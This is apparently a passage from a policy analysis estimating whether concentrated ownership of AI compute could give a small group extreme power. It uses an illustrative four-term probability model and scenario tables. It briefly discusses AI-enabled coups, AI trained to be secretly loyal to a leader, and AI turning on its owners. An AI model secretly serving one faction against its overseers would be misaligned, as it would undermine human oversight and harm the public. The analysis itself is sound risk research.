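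**Ownership spreads out.** The five largest owners' share of AI compute falls below 60% as neoclouds, infrastructure funds and governments buy more of each year's chips, and no developer uses more than 10% of the total. This has perhaps a 20% chance, since it requires hyperscalers to cut spending while others keep buying. The clearest early evidence would be chip rental prices falling for a year or more while AI use keeps growing, along with sales of bankrupt data centers to buyers outside the five largest owners.

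## How should these findings change an estimate of power concentration?

A few companies could own three-quarters of the world's AI compute in 2030 without gaining power over everyone else. Gaining that power would also depend on what AI can do by then and who could stop them. Several researchers have assessed the overall risk of AI-driven power concentration, but no published forecast appears to isolate compute ownership as a cause.

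### What published assessments say about compute

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but doesn't estimate its probability. Its profile of the problem describes three ways a small group could gain such power: using AI to seize control of institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, or keeping other people from understanding what is happening in time to resist. Compute is a secondary factor in the profile. A merger in its invented scenario gives one company 60% of the compute behind American AI, and one suggested remedy is to build data centers in democracies outside the United States. The profile also gives four reasons why power might stay distributed, none of which depends on who owns the chips: AI may be less capable than expected, automated AI research may not cause runaway progress, existing institutions may cope, and people seeking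 power may fear that their AI would turn on them.

Funders also treat compute as one concern among many. In 2026, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy offered funding in twelve areas, including building compute in democracies, according to *New RFP on extreme power concentration*.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey to give a probability. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions in three rounds, and could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Those who rated power centralization gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Their average estimate fell to 11% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

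Neither figure can be used as an estimate of extreme power concentration. The survey's threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was $100 billion, which is less than Anthropic has promised to pay Google for compute. The survey's definition of the risk also included greater social inequality. Experts named economies of scale in compute as one reason the risk would persist, but they weren't asked how much of the 18% came from compute.

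Tom Davidson, a coauthor of *AI-Enabled Coups*, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), but called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the estimate a 30-year horizon. Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop the most powerful AI and that their leaders would want more influence. Two further steps seemed less likely to Davidson. Somebody would have to decide to do something drastic, such as training AI to be secretly loyal to them, and the plan would have to work. At 40% each, these two steps give 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly the same range as 10%. Davidson also wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president could try. If each had an independent 10% chance of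 success, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%. This reasoning doesn't include compute ownership as a separate step.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will keep improving quickly, but argues that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. It describes institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. On this view, a president who wanted to replace a ministry's staff with AI would face many of the same delays as a company, such as incompatible records and laws that require an official's signature. These delays would give courts and legislators more time to respond, but they might still act slowly, since American railroad regulation took decades. The paper also predicts that highly capable models will stay widely available, which would weaken the developers' position more than the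 chip owners'.

Other forecasts cover only the concentration of compute, not of political power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicts in the newsletter The AI Corner that two AI developers will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. Those developers would still need a way to turn that compute into control over other people.

### A model with four terms

A simple model can show which findings matter most. Take the outcome to be that, by 2040, a small group uses its control of compute to gain extreme power. The probability is the product of four terms, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

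P = P(compute is decisive) × P(few parties hold it) × P(they can exclude others) × P(nothing restrains them)

The values below are illustrative. They show how the model works and are not forecasts.

| Term | What has to be true | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | AI can do so much of the work of governments, armies and companies that having the most compute could decide who rules | 40% |
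| Few holders | A handful of parties control most large-scale compute | 80% |
| Exclusion | They can deny it to others, who can't find enough elsewhere | 50% |
| No restraint | No law, rival or state stops them | 10% |

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.016, or 1.6%

The first term is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating all human labor, the date was 2116. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, and a ruler wouldn't need to automate every job.

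The 80% estimate for few holders is the combined chance of the two 2030 scenarios in which a few companies own or use most of the compute. Even current ownership is uncertain. Stead and Hobbs put the combined share held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds, while Epoch AI's count puts it at just over half.

The estimate for exclusion is 50% because the largest owner has only a quarter of the world's compute, so several owners would have to refuse the same customer. A shortage could also shut a customer out without any agreement among the owners. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that people need a practical ability to contest decisions, and that it isn't enough for another product to exist in theory. A second cloud company with no spare chips would not give customers that ability.

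The last term is low because courts, competitors, voters and foreign governments would all have to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Someone who expects AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders should choose a number higher than 10%.

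Because the estimate is a product of probabilities, it would rise most if the smallest of them became certain. It would rise from 1.6% to only 2% if it were certain that few parties would hold most compute, but to 16% if restraint were certain to fail. Ownership is already concentrated, so news that the hyperscalers have bought more chips should change the estimate less than news that a government has ignored a court order about chips.

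### Four changes

Each row below starts from 1.6% and changes only the term that the event affects most.

| Event | Term | Change in the term | New estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needs fall tenfold for everyone | Exclusion | 50% to 40% | 1.3% | Down by a fifth |
| Distributed training reaches frontier scale | Exclusion | 50% to 45% | 1.4% | Down by a tenth |
| Ownership spreads to twenty equal holders | Few holders | 80% to 20% | 0.4% | Down by three-quarters |
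| One government commands all domestic compute | No restraint | 10% to 30% | 4.8% | Three times as high |

The sizes of these changes are judgments, and the directions are more reliable.

If algorithms become ten times more efficient for everyone, the ratio between large and small owners stays the same, so the few-holders term doesn't change. Excluding others becomes harder because a given task takes fewer chips, which lowers the estimate. But the largest owners could also run more copies of their AI systems, which might make AI labor decisive sooner. If that raised the first term from 40% to 50%, the estimate would return to 1.6%. More efficient algorithms are therefore a weak reason to lower the estimate.

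If independent groups could train frontier models over the internet, open-weight models might no longer trail by half a year. People would still need chips to run them at scale, so the exclusion term would fall only slightly. These groups would also need enough compute to train a frontier model, which could mean that ownership had already spread. If the few-holders term fell to 60% as well, the estimate would be about 1.1%. If Google used the same methods to connect its own sites, the exclusion term wouldn't fall, and the no-restraint term might rise because no single town could delay the training.

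Spreading ownership would lower the estimate most. Three owners together now hold a majority of the world's compute, whereas with twenty equal owners it would take eleven. Control of compute would still add something to the estimate, because a few developers could rent most of the chips, and twenty American owners would all be subject to one government.

Government command raises the estimate because it removes a major outside check on the owners. Courts and elections would remain, so the last term rises to 30% instead of 100%. In practice, the two middle terms would rise too. If few holders became certain and exclusion rose to 80%, the estimate would be:

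0.40 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 9.6%

That is six times the starting figure, so a policy that moved compute from large companies to the government could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

The two technical changes, tenfold efficiency and distributed training, have much less effect. Applying the table's changes for both would lower the estimate only to about 1.2%. Anyone who was worried about compute ownership before learning about them should be a little less worried, unless they also expect chips to change hands.

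### Why the estimate could be far off

Because the inputs are multiplied together, small disagreements about each one can produce very different estimates. An optimist might choose 20%, 60%, 25% and 3%, which gives 0.09%. A pessimist might choose 70%, 95%, 80% and 30%, which gives 16%, almost 180 times as much. None of these inputs is absurd, so the model is better for comparing the effects of changes than for producing a number to quote.

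The terms are also correlated. Suppose that in half of all possible futures exclusion has an 80% chance and restraint an 18% chance of failing, and that in the other half these chances are 20% and 2%. The averages are still 50% and 10%, but the chance of both is:

(0.80 × 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.02) ÷ 2 = 7.4%

Multiplying the averages gives only 5%, and using the correct figure instead raises the overall estimate from 1.6% to 2.4%. Owners who could cut off their rivals would plausibly also have more means to resist regulators. Anyone choosing the last number should therefore imagine a world in which the first three conditions already hold, rather than today's world.

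The model also doesn't account for how long the power lasts. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only if it becomes entrenched. If the 10% covers gaining power but not keeping it, and only half of such regimes would last, the estimate falls to 0.8%.

Power could also become concentrated without any unusual control of compute. Davidson describes a president putting loyal AI software on military robots that the government already owns. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that automation weakens workers' bargaining power even when many rivals control the AI, because capital is much more concentrated than labor. If these other routes had a combined 10% chance and were independent of the compute route, the total would be:

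1 − (0.90 × 0.984) ≈ 11.4%

Eliminating the compute route would then lower the total only to 10%. Davidson's 10% can't be used directly as the estimate for the other routes, because it probably includes some coups that depend on control of compute.

### Three outcomes that need separate estimates

The 1.6% combines corporate control, domestic autocracy and dominance by one country. Suppose the 10% for no restraint consists of 2 points for a company, 7 for a country's own leaders and 1 for a country dominating the others. If one government then takes command of its domestic compute and the term rises to 30%, the points might become 0, 27 and 3:

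| Outcome | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | 0.32% | About 0% |
| Domestic autocracy | 1.12% | 4.32% |
| Dominance by one country | 0.16% | 0.48% |
| Total | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The total risk triples even though the risk from companies almost disappears. People who worry about company executives could reasonably disagree with people who worry about the president over whether this is an improvement.

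A fuller model would use different values for the other terms too. A would-be autocrat needs enough compute to run one country, so a share of the world total is the wrong measure. Davidson considers China and Russia at very large risk because their leaders already hold so much power, even though Chinese companies own less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. For dominance by one country, the few-holders term is high, since American companies own at least three-quarters of that compute. But the decisive term should be much lower, because the leading country would also have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Replacing five American owners with twenty would hardly change the estimate of one country's dominance.

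The three outcomes can also lead to one another. Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to dominate the world completely if it stays democratic, partly because competition between its companies to sell AI abroad would keep prices down. A dictator could order them all to charge extortionate prices, so a higher estimate for autocracy in the United States should also raise the estimate for American dominance.
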